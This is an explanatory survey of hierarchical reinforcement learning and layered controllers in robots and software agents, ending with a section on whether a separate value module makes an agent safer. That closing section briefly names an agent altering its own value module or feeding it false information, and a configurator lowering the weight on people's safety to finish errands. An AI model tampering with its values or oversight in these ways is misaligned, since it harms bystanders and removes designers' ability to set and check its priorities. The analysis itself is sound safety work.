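When a manager and a worker learn together, the manager's experience goes out of date because the worker's response to its orders changes. Suppose the home robot's manager orders a move of 3 metres, and the half-trained worker covers only 1. The manager records that this order leads to a spot 1 metre away. A week later the worker can cover the full 3 metres, but the manager may still avoid the order because of the outdated record. Learning only from fresh experience avoids the problem but takes far more practice.

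Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, correct the old records instead. In their method, HIRO, the manager orders a change in position, g, every few steps. The worker's reward at each step is minus its distance from the target:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

If the robot is at the 2-metre mark, receives an order to advance 3 metres and reaches the 4-metre mark, its reward is −|2 + 3 − 4| = −1.

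Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the order in it with one that would make today's worker behave as the old worker did. It scores each candidate order by comparing the recorded actions aᵢ with the actions μ that the current worker would take:

score = −½ · Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

Suppose the old worker drove at speeds of 0.5 and 0.5. Given the original order of 3 metres, the current worker would drive at 1.0 and 1.0, which scores −0.25. Given an order of 1 metre, it would drive at 0.5 and 0.4, which scores −0.005. HIRO therefore changes the recorded order to 1 metre, so that the record closely matches how the current worker would behave. It tries ten candidates each time: the original order, the actual change in position, and eight random variations on that change.

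Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged "ant" robot. The robot succeeded in 99 percent of attempts at a maze, 92 percent at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66 percent at one that required pushing a block into a gap to cross it. A flat learner and a rival feudal design both made almost no progress, though the team had to reconstruct the feudal design because its official code was not available.

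HIRO still did quite well without relabelling, which helped most in the two block tasks. The instability therefore hinders learning, but a hierarchy can sometimes learn despite it. A later comparison on an ant maze, in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), also found that relabelling speeds up learning. HIRO's version did better there than one based on hindsight, which treats the position the worker reached as if it had been the goal it was given.

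### Motor primitives from recorded human movement

Another way to give the manager a stable worker is to finish training the worker first, as Merel and colleagues did with their simulated humanoids. The worker learned motor primitives (reusable pieces of movement such as a step or a turn) from motion capture, which records the positions of a person's joints over time.

In the merged imitation network, the upper half compresses the next moments of a recording into a short code, and the lower half turns that code and the body's joint readings into joint commands. For a new task, the researchers keep only the lower half. Even a random code tends to produce something like human movement instead of twitching, so a new manager starts exploring from useful behaviour.

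However, a fixed lower layer can limit what the manager achieves. One HIRO experiment trained the worker on random targets for 2 million steps and then froze it. This improved results in a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, but worsened them in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed different movements at different stages. A worker trained on rich recordings of humans might have done better because it would have had more movements to draw on.

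### Why hierarchy helps

HIRO beat flat learning by a wide margin, but that result alone doesn't show why. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separated four possible benefits of hierarchy in four ant tasks, using HIRO as the main example.

| Possible benefit | What they found |
|---|---|
| The manager learns from longer stretches of time | It helps, but a flat learner gains as much by adding up rewards over several steps |
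| The manager learns about meaningful orders, not joint movements | No noticeable effect |
| The agent explores in longer stretches | It helps, including in flat learners |
| The agent explores by trying meaningful orders | It helps, including in flat learners |

The key experiment trained a flat "shadow" learner alongside the hierarchy, using 70 percent of its own experience and 30 percent of the hierarchy's. When it added up rewards over three steps, the shadow roughly matched the hierarchy in three tasks and did slightly worse in the maze. This suggests that the hierarchy's advantage does not lie in how it represents decisions, because the shadow should then have failed even with good experience.

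The team then tried to produce good experience without a manager. One method used two flat controllers, one that learned the task and one that learned to reach random positions, and switched between them at random every few steps. Another switched among five controllers that all learned the task. Each method matched the hierarchy in three of the four tasks but fell short in a different one.

An agent that explores at random travels farther if it keeps each choice for several steps. If it picks left or right at random for each of 100 one-metre steps, it typically ends up about √100 = 10 metres from where it began. If it keeps each choice for 10 steps, it makes 10 moves of 10 metres and typically ends up 10 × √10, or about 32 metres, away, which is farther than it would almost ever get by choosing at every step.

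Nachum and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies succeeded mainly because they explored better. The flat alternatives still used separate networks for separate purposes, and merging those networks made both the flat alternatives and HIRO perform worse. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the need for a manager than against modularity. It covered only a few two-layer designs and did not test whether skills carry over to new tasks.

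### Later tests in other settings

Hierarchical agents can outperform flat ones even when they cannot explore during training, so better exploration cannot explain all of their advantage. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In one large ant maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL succeeded 90 percent of the time, against 16 percent for a comparable flat method.

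Subgoals help partly because the values of neighbouring states differ very little when the goal is far away. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a state n steps away has a value of γⁿ. At 10 steps from the goal, a step forwards leads to a value 0.018 higher than a step back. At 500 steps the difference is only 0.00013, and small errors in the learned values can easily hide it. A nearby subgoal makes the difference clear again. Zhou and Kao found that subgoals also help because the recordings contain many good examples of reaching nearby places, but few of reaching any particular distant one by a good route.

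They used both findings to train a flat controller. A helper network first learns to reach nearby subgoals, and the flat controller then learns to copy the helper's actions for subgoals that lead towards the distant goal. Only the flat controller runs after training. Across 20 sets of recordings, it had a higher average success rate than HIQL on 14 and was never more than 3 percentage points behind. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 35 percent of the time, against 12 percent for HIQL. This extends the 2019 finding that a flat controller can match a hierarchy. It also corrects that finding, because subgoals help with more than exploration and the flat controller still needed them during training.

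Hierarchy has a stronger record on harder or changing tasks. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the upper layer issued a written instruction every 8 steps. A flat agent with access to the same data learned the simpler tasks but not the harder ones. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) reports that a flat agent had beaten Director, a well-known hierarchical agent, on most of a standard set of movement tasks. Director did better in complicated mazes. The paper also argues that hierarchies adapt to new tasks with less training because only the upper layer needs retraining, a benefit the 2019 experiments left out. Physical robots can also gain from a planning layer. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a robot placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly with a well-designed planner and 3 of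 15 without one.

### Temporal abstraction inside trained sequence models

A network trained only to predict the next action can develop something like options. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, trained on recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated ant. The recordings had no rewards and no labels for the current destination, but a simple classifier could read the destination from the grid model's internal activity. A small adjustment to the activity about halfway through either the grid model or the ant model made the agent head for a chosen location.

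The team then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce these adjustments. Each adjustment comes from a code z, and a gate β between 0 and 1 determines when the code changes:

z(new) = β · z(candidate) + (1 − β) · z(old)

The old code stays in place when β is near 0 and is replaced by a new one when β is near 1, so the gate works much like an option's stopping rule. The gate learned to open when the destination changed, even though the metacontroller was given no labels for those changes. Learning was easier at this stage because the metacontroller's input included each whole recording, even what happened later. For trial-and-error learning, the team replaced the part that depended on the future with one that used only the past.

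The final test required longer sequences of locations in new orders, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. Picking actions at random from the trained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions therefore rarely received a reward to learn from, and it did not solve the task within a million attempts. Reinforcement learning on the codes reached a high success rate.

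Forcing the gate to open at every step ruined the result, as did training the model and the metacontroller together. Joint training usually produced a gate that opened once at the start and never again, similar to how a single option takes over in option-critic. Freezing the lower layer was essential here but hurt HIRO in its harder tasks. A likely reason is that this model had already learned all the necessary movements from expert recordings, while HIRO's frozen worker had trained only on random targets.

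The recordings came from agents that were moving from one subgoal to the next, so they contained a hierarchy that the model could learn. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models, where the useful subgoals are much less obvious. Researchers have also applied ideas from options to other kinds of large network. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on option-critic's stopping rule for models that use only some of their subnetworks at a time.

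### A puzzle solver whose hierarchy mattered little

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how easily a model's performance can be attributed to its hierarchy when another component is responsible. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues released HRM, a small, brain-inspired network with a slow module for planning and a fast module for details. They reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

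ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize calls impressive for a network of this size, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system to measure its contribution. When they replaced HRM's two modules with an untuned ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about 5 percentage points of the original. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the gap.

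Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's draft answer back in for revision. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes in total doubled it. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both answered in a single pass.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two sets of ablations that also found the separate modules were not the main cause of HRM's performance, and it analyses the model as if it had only one module. These results are weak evidence about robots, because HRM's two modules update a shared internal state and differ mainly in how often they run, and because a puzzle, unlike a robot's surroundings, does not change while the model is solving it.

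### What these methods separate

Hierarchical reinforcement learning mainly separates timescales, and often objectives as well. It separates perception much less consistently.

| Method | What the lower layer learns from | What the layers sense |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal learning | Reward for obeying the manager | The manager gets a coarse location, the worker a finer one |
| MAXQ | The subtask that the designer defined | Subtasks can use more detail than the layer that selects them |
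| Option-critic | Reward for the whole task | Both levels use the same state |
| HIRO | Distance from the position the manager ordered | Both levels use the same state, and the worker also gets the order |
| Motor primitives | Recorded human movements | The upper layer gets vision and the task, the lower layer joint readings and a code |

In HIRO and option-critic, each level processes the same observations for its own task, so perception is duplicated rather than handled in a separate layer. An error in those observations can cause mistakes at both levels at once.

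None of these methods has a separate layer for motivation. A manager determines what its worker pursues, but the manager's reward comes from the designer. Suppose the home robot receives a reward of 10 for each cup it delivers and nothing for staying charged. If γ is 0.99 and the next request is 500 steps away, the reward for that delivery is discounted to about 0.07, and even a small penalty for the energy used in driving to the charger outweighs it. A drive to recharge would not depend on when the next request came. The designer can add a penalty for a low battery, but then the designer rather than the hierarchy decides how much the battery matters.

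## Layered controllers in today's robots and software agents

Most layered robots of 2025 and 2026 learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The network is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints into movements. Engineers build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, by training it further on robot recordings.

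A flat VLA goes straight from "clean the kitchen" to joint movements. A hierarchical one first produces a message, z, about what to do next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes a split that amounts to

p(z, A) = p_high(z | I, ℓ) · p_low(A | I, q, z)

Here, I denotes the camera images, ℓ the user's instruction, q the joint readings and A a chunk of upcoming actions. The message can be a short sentence, a path drawn on the image, a picture of the desired result or a motion command. The lower layer receives the images but not the user's instruction. The home robot's lower layer would receive "pick up the cup" and could detect the person in the way, but it would have no information about who wanted the cup or why.

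SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots now pair a planning model with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This arrangement resembles the three-layer architectures of 1990s robots, except that neural networks now learn much of what programmers once wrote by hand.

### Helix 02 and its three speeds

Figure, which builds humanoid robots, presented a three-layer controller in January 2026. The parts and rates below come from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

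| Layer | What it receives | What it produces | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images and language | A learned code for the current behaviour | Slower than the other two |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint readings, System 2's code | A target for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Joint readings, the body's motion, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 times a second |

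System 0 therefore makes five corrections for each new target. Figure's *Helix* describes the 2025 version, in which System 2 ran seven to nine times a second, so System 1 produced about 25 targets for each System 2 update. A robot walking at one metre a second covers about 12 centimetres between those updates. If someone steps out in front of it, System 1 can use its own camera input to respond without waiting for System 2.

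By the time System 2 finishes, the scene its code describes has changed a little. Sense-plan-act robots had the same problem with outdated plans, on a much larger scale. During training, Figure added a time gap between the two layers' inputs equal to the delay on the real robot, so System 1 learned to act on slightly old codes.

In the 2025 version, the code was a single vector, a list of numbers whose meaning nobody assigned in advance. Figure trained the two layers together, so errors in System 1's movements also adjusted System 2 through the vector. Training therefore shaped the code to suit System 1.

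System 0 is a small network of 10 million parameters, trained separately and entirely in simulation. It learned to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement while keeping the robot balanced. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Merel and colleagues trained the lower layer of their simulated humanoids in much the same way.

Figure divided Helix 02 into layers by timescale, not by limb. Many earlier humanoids had one controller for walking and another for the arms, and switched between them, so the robot would stop walking, steady its body, reach, grasp and then walk again. Figure argues that one network should control the whole body, because lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forwards changes its reach.

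In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human help. While carrying things, it pushes a drawer shut with a hip and raises the dishwasher door with a foot. The video is good evidence that three layers can control a whole humanoid through a long task, but Figure gives no success rate, number of attempts or comparison with a version that lacks one of the layers.

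### Vectors, sentences and tool calls

NVIDIA's humanoid model also passes learned numbers between its layers, but many more of them. In *GR00T N1* (2025), System 2 is a vision-language model (VLM) that runs 10 times a second, and System 1 produces movements 120 times a second. System 1 reads the VLM's internal activity at the network's twelfth layer rather than a finished answer in words. Reading from this layer made the robot faster and more successful than reading from the last one.

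System 1 then turns random numbers into movements in four steps. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4. An ideal network would predict the difference, 1.2, and add a quarter of it at each step, which moves the value to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The network does this for 16 upcoming actions at once, in about 64 milliseconds.

NVIDIA trained the two modules together, except for the language part of the VLM, which it kept frozen throughout. Its description of them as jointly trained from end to end is therefore only partly true. Freezing protects what the model learned from text, but it also prevents errors in movement from changing how the model processes language.

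In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) have the upper layer pass the lower layer an ordinary sentence instead. Their company, Physical Intelligence, trained the two layers separately from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The upper layer reads the user's request and the camera images, then writes a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. When a user told the robot "that's not trash", it put down the bowl it had picked up.

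Few robot recordings contain such requests, so Shi and colleagues had a larger model write them. They cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and gave the model each skill's images and label, such as "pick up KitKat". The model then wrote a request that could have led to that skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" The upper layer learned to produce the label from the request.

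Two months later, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined both layers in one model. The model first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements using only the images and that subtask. The same network does both jobs, with a smaller set of added parameters for the movements, so the layers are separate only in the order of calculation. The model sits directly above simple motor loops, with no separate route planning or collision detection.

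In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind connects two models through a tool call. The upper model, called the orchestrator, can use the action model the same way it uses a web search. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the weather and the itinerary, then sends the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". Before the robot moves, the action model may break this down into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and then into internal notes such as "move the gripper to the left".

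| System | What passes down | Are the layers trained together? |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | One learned vector | Yes |
| Helix 02 | Learned codes, then joint targets | System 0 was trained separately |
| GR00T N1 | Internal activity of the VLM | Yes, except the frozen language part |
| Hi Robot | A sentence | No |
| π0.5 | A sentence | Yes, because one model does both jobs |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | A sentence, sent as a tool call | They are two models, each adapted from Gemini for its own job |

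A sentence carries less information than a vector, since no short command can specify exactly how hard to grip a cup. But an engineer can read a sentence, a person can type a replacement, and either layer can be swapped for another that uses the same language. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues replaced the upper layer with a human or GPT-4o.

### Does the extra layer help?

Shi and colleagues compared layered and flat robot controllers on three tasks: clearing a table, making a sandwich and fetching groceries. They ran 20 trials of each method per task, without telling the scorer which method was running. Users gave instructions such as "bus only the yellowish things" and changed their minds halfway. The two scores measured how often the robot's choice matched the request and how many objects ended up in the right place.

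The fairest comparison is with a flat VLA trained on the same invented requests. Hi Robot beat it by an average of 34 percentage points on one score and 19 on the other. The flat model tended to default to clearing everything from the table. However, removing the invented requests from Hi Robot's training lowered its scores by 46 and 39 points, more than removing the upper layer did. The score for matching the request is also less reliable for flat models because they issue no commands, so the evaluator had to guess what the robot was trying to do.

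When a human expert typed the commands, the lower layer carried them out almost perfectly, so the remaining failures came mostly from the upper layer choosing the wrong step. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no training on robot data, worked poorly as the upper layer. It lost track of the scene once the robot started moving, and at one point issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

Black and colleagues ran a more revealing test in mock homes that were new to the robot. They compared the full π0.5 with a version that had learned to write subtasks during training but skipped that step when it ran. The full model did best, and the version that skipped the step came second. A version that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. Much of the benefit of hierarchy therefore came from the training data, and a robot can keep that benefit without writing subtasks when it runs.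 Zhou and Kao found the same with subgoals in simulated mazes.

The two studies differ on how much the extra step helps while the robot is operating, perhaps because their tasks differed. The π0.5 robots did ordinary chores such as putting dishes in the sink, where the next step is usually obvious from the scene. The Hi Robot users interrupted the robot and set unusual conditions, so rechecking the request every second helped more.

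*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a larger gap on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. The action model alone made at most 44 percent progress on any task, while the layered system often came close to 80 percent. The gap overstates the contribution of layering itself, because three of the tasks, including sorting rubbish by local rules and cooking for someone with a nut allergy, required a web search, which only the orchestrator could do. The action model is also smaller than the orchestrator and was trained mainly to produce movements.

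The same team replaced its orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash on top | Specialised orchestrator on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from planning. The action model also failed less often, although both systems used the same one, perhaps because clearer instructions are easier to carry out. Being able to separate failures by layer is a practical advantage over a flat controller.

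### The largest controlled comparison

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, the Google DeepMind study with the fruit-sorting robot, also reports much larger tests in simulation. A two-armed robot moved cups, cubes, fruit and pens around a table. Each category had five tasks with 200 trials per task, and every version used the same VLA.

| Version | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks that need interpretation |
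|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 70% | 25% | 51% |
| Simple hierarchy | 70% | 41% | 66% |
| Best hierarchy | 78% | 67% | 81% |

"Put the banana in the bowl" was a short task, while "put the sourest fruit in the bowl" required interpretation. The simple hierarchy did not help with short tasks because the VLA could already follow those instructions.

Most of the long tasks consisted of two placements. If each placement succeeded 70 percent of the time, both would succeed about 49 percent of the time. The flat VLA completed only 25 percent of the long tasks, so it had more trouble following a two-part instruction than moving objects. The best hierarchy completed 67 percent, slightly above the 61 percent predicted from its short-task success rate, so combining the steps caused almost no additional failures.

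The simulator gave the best version an unfair advantage by giving its planner data on which objects were touching and supplying data to the detector that judged whether each step had succeeded. On the real robot, the best version had no such help and still placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly over five trials, against 9 for the simple hierarchy, though this was a small test. The team also repeated the comparison with other companies' models, using π0.5 as the lower layer, in three tasks with 150 trials each. The best hierarchy succeeded 84 percent of the time, the simple one 70 percent and the flat VLA 43 percent.

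These results are strong evidence that a planner helps a VLA trained only on short tasks. They are weaker evidence against flat control in general, because the study did not test a flat VLA trained on subtasks, the version that came second in the π0.5 experiment.

### What the planner needs from the layer below

The DeepMind team also changed one part of the hierarchy at a time. Making the planner larger had little effect, with success rates of 76, 71 and 73 percent for planners of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Letting a small planner reason before answering helped more, raising its success on long tasks from 49 to 58 percent. *τ0-VLA* (2026) makes this reasoning optional, so its upper layer can use its first proposal or do more computation before choosing a subtask. BB1 involved a similar choice about when more reasoning was worth the time.

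The lower layer was more sensitive, and more practice at its movements can make it less useful to the layer above. After extra training on demonstrations from the test simulator, a small VLA's success on long tasks fell from 41 to 8 percent, probably because it became worse at following instructions worded in new ways. Training π0.5 on a single instruction also cut its success, from 73 to 32 percent.

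Developers now treat this responsiveness as a goal in itself. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains a lower layer to accept several kinds of command. Physical Intelligence also calls its later model steerable in the title of the *π0.7* paper (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

Perception was a weak point of the planner. It completed 39 percent of the long tasks when given only camera images, and 48 percent when a VLM first marked the position of each object and then described the scene in words, even though the images already contained all of that information. A description written without first marking the objects did not help. This is one of the few direct tests of a separate perception step, and the results support having one, at least for long tasks, though tasks that needed interpretation showed no gain.

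The planner also needs to know when a step is over. The team tried three rules on the long tasks:

- A detector that checks whether the command has succeeded led to 57 percent success.
- Returning control to the planner every eight seconds led to 52 percent.
- Letting the planner predict how long each step would take led to 44 percent.

Without the simulator's data, a detector would probably make more mistakes. An error rate of 10 percent did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success were much more damaging than missed successes, probably because the planner moved on from unfinished steps. Speed also matters, since a slow model's report of success may already be out of date, as *Gemini Robotics 1.5* notes.

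Better lower layers may eventually reduce the need for a planner, and the DeepMind team accepts that a perfect VLA would make one almost pointless. The team expects future VLAs to be excellent at short commands but not at long ones. To imitate such a model, it wrote a controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly and did nothing when it could not parse a command. With this controller, the full hierarchy succeeded about 95 percent of the time, and removing parts of the hierarchy could reduce success to nearly zero. But the controller was built to need short commands, so this result partly follows from the test's design.

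All of these experiments used static scenes and ignored the planner's response time. They therefore did not test the situations the fast layers are meant for, such as a person stepping into the robot's path while System 2 is still working.

### HomeBody, which drops the learned middle layer

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask in *HomeBody* whether a robot with a strong enough general model still needs a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Their system, from Stanford and Caltech, connects OpenAI's GPT Astra directly to a library of motor skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The skills are navigating, picking up, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. The model chooses a skill and a target, the robot runs the skill, and the model receives the result.

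The robot first explores the room, and GPT Astra chooses where it goes and looks. The system saves images and distance measurements, which the same model uses to build a simulated copy of the room. This copy gives the system a memory of things that are out of view. In one of the two tasks shown, a person asks the robot to bring medicine, which is in a closed drawer, and to throw away a bad carton. The robot finds the drawer from its stored images, opens it with its right hand, delivers the medicine and disposes of the carton with its left hand.

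Huh and colleagues did not train the system for that kitchen or train any new movement networks. The general model should be easy to replace with a better one, because nothing else in the system was trained to fit it. However, the robot can do only what its library allows. Helix 02 could close a drawer with its hip, but a model restricted to five skills cannot command that movement. The robot is also slow in places, and the clip of it picking an object out of a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

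HomeBody replaces a learned layer with a fixed menu of skills and has a far more capable planner choose from it. Part of the middle layer remains, since the skills retry locally, correct themselves with the camera and report their results, much like the reactive action packages of the 1990s. HomeBody was demonstrated on two tasks and was not compared with the same robot using a vision-language-action model (VLA).

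Other developers are improving the middle layer instead. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, still includes a vision-language-action model (VLA). According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), it can operate a humanoid's five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements.

### Software agents

An agent that operates a computer doesn't have to balance, so it has little use for a System 0. Its designers still have to decide how to divide memory, planning and action. In 2023, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a framework for this, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), using terms from cognitive architectures such as Soar.

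CoALA gives an agent a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories: one for past experiences, one for facts and one for procedures. Procedures include both the agent's program code and the skills in the language model's parameters. External actions affect the world, such as clicking a button. Internal actions retrieve a memory, reason about the contents of working memory, or store something new. On each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, which resembles how Soar proposes and chooses operators.

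The framework is a way to describe and compare agents, not a program, and the paper includes no test of whether agents built this way perform better. It also makes one boundary less clear than it is in Soar, because an engineer can read each of Soar's rules, while the procedures inside a language model are spread over billions of numbers.

Computer-use agents often separate planning from perception. A general model selects an action, such as clicking "the blue Save button", and a second model, trained to find things on screens, turns that description into a position in pixels. Agent S2, which the company Simular released in 2025, had specialist models like the second one. It also divided planning between a manager, which split the task into subgoals, and a worker, which carried them out. The manager revised the remaining subgoals after each one was finished.

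Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2, dropped the manager. A single worker now plans and replans, and it can write and run code. The usual test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. With the same language model, GPT-5, and up to 100 steps per task, Agent S2 completed about 49 percent of the tasks and Agent S3 about 63 percent. Agent S2's original score, with an older model and 50 steps, was about 35 percent, so comparing the two published headline results would greatly exaggerate the effect of the redesign.

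Some of the improvement comes from the ability to write code rather than from removing the manager, but the result still counts against the idea that an extra planning layer always helps. A worker that can plan for itself gains little from a list of subgoals, and may lose time on one that no longer matches what is on the screen. The DeepMind robots had more to gain from a planning layer because their VLA could not plan for itself.

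Agent S3 had fewer layers working on different timescales, but it was still divided by function and kept the separate model for finding items on the screen. In October 2025 its developers raised the score to about 70 percent, close to the 72 percent that people achieve, without adding a layer to the controller. They ran several attempts at each task and chose the best.

### Goals from the user, priorities from training

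None of these systems has a separate layer for motivation. The user's instruction supplies the goal, and the upper layer turns it into steps. CoALA keeps active goals in working memory but has no module that generates needs or changes their strength over time. Some motivation systems treat exploration as a drive, but in HomeBody even exploration begins with an instruction: "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!"

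In Hi Robot, a user can interrupt the robot with "leave it alone", and the new request immediately overrides the current task. The user can then signal that the robot may return to the earlier task. The user therefore does part of a motivation system's job by deciding which goal takes priority and when that changes.

Without such help, the choice depends on what the model learned. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. It had a single task and chose a poor next step, unlike a simulated animal that dithers between food and water because the two needs are similarly strong. CLARION's bonus for the current goal might reduce such dithering, but a designer could not add it to π0.5, which has no stored goal strength.

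If the home robot had one of these controllers, a designer could add "battery at 12 percent" to the text that the upper layer reads. The model might well decide to recharge before fetching the cup, because it has learned from human writing that machines need power. But no number in the system would represent the need to recharge, so the designer could not measure or increase the strength of that need. Rewording the owner's request might also change the decision.

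Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the newer orchestrator stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resumes work only when the area is clear. The robot behaves as though the person's safety takes priority over its task. That priority comes from the training and instructions of the same model that interprets the scene and plans the work.

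## Whether a separate value module makes an agent safer

Unlike today's layered robots, an agent with a value module has a separate part that scores situations as good or bad. An engineer could find and change the number that sets how much a person's safety matters relative to an errand. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, have each described such an agent, though they disagree about safety.

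### LeCun's cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a proposed agent rather than a working system. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

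The cost is a single number for the agent's discomfort, so it works like a reward with the sign reversed. It has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic cost that designers hard-wire for conditions such as a low battery, excessive force or pain in a nearby person. Each TC is part of the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs and can also direct the agent towards a subgoal. The configurator sets the weights u and v. LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside changes can alter the intrinsic costs, so that the agent does not drift towards bad behaviour.

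Suppose the home robot meets a person in the hallway and compares two plans, with every weight set to 1. The critic supplies the cost of leaving the cup undelivered.

| Plan | Low battery | Person close | Cup undelivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the person | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wait for the person to pass | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The robot drives past. If the weight on closeness to people were 2, driving past would cost 1.4 and the robot would wait.

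This kind of comparison happens in what LeCun calls Mode 2. The actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the series until the total is low. The agent then carries out the first action or two and starts again. In Mode 1, a policy turns the perceived state directly into an action without using the world model or the cost module. Mode 2 is slow and can handle only one task at a time, so the agent trains Mode 1 policies to copy the actions it has worked out in Mode 2, which is another example of amortized control.

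### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes's *Two Subsystems* (2026) divides the brain in a similar way. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies.

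The steering subsystem sends rewards to the learning subsystem, a general-purpose learner, and these rewards shape what it becomes good at. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, a human cortex is rewarded for social status and a squirrel's cortex for burying nuts. The steering subsystem can also act alone. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects birds connects directly to one for running away, because a mouse that had to learn this by trial and error might be killed the first time it got it wrong.

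Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the model a remarkable synthesis. The article's author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, so this support is not entirely independent. LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about where the brain keeps its fixed values. LeCun compares his fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. If Byrnes is right, the amygdala is closer to LeCun's critic than to his intrinsic cost.

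### The safety argument

The case for a separate value module depends on four premises:

1. The agent's values sit in one identifiable place.
2. Designers can specify the contents of that place correctly.
3. The rest of the agent acts to lower the cost that the module computes.
4. The agent does not alter the module or feed it false information.

A perfectly modular agent can still be dangerous if any of these premises is false. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* uses the usual names for two of them. The second premise is outer alignment, which means that the reward reflects the designer's intentions. The third is inner alignment, which means that the agent's estimates of its plans match the reward those plans would bring.

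### Values in more than one place

In LeCun's design, the robot's priorities depend on the intrinsic costs, the weights, the critic and the Mode 1 policies. Only the intrinsic costs are fixed. In the hallway example, changing a weight reversed the robot's decision while every intrinsic cost stayed the same. A configurator that lowered the weight on people to finish errands sooner would change the robot's priorities without altering the intrinsic costs.

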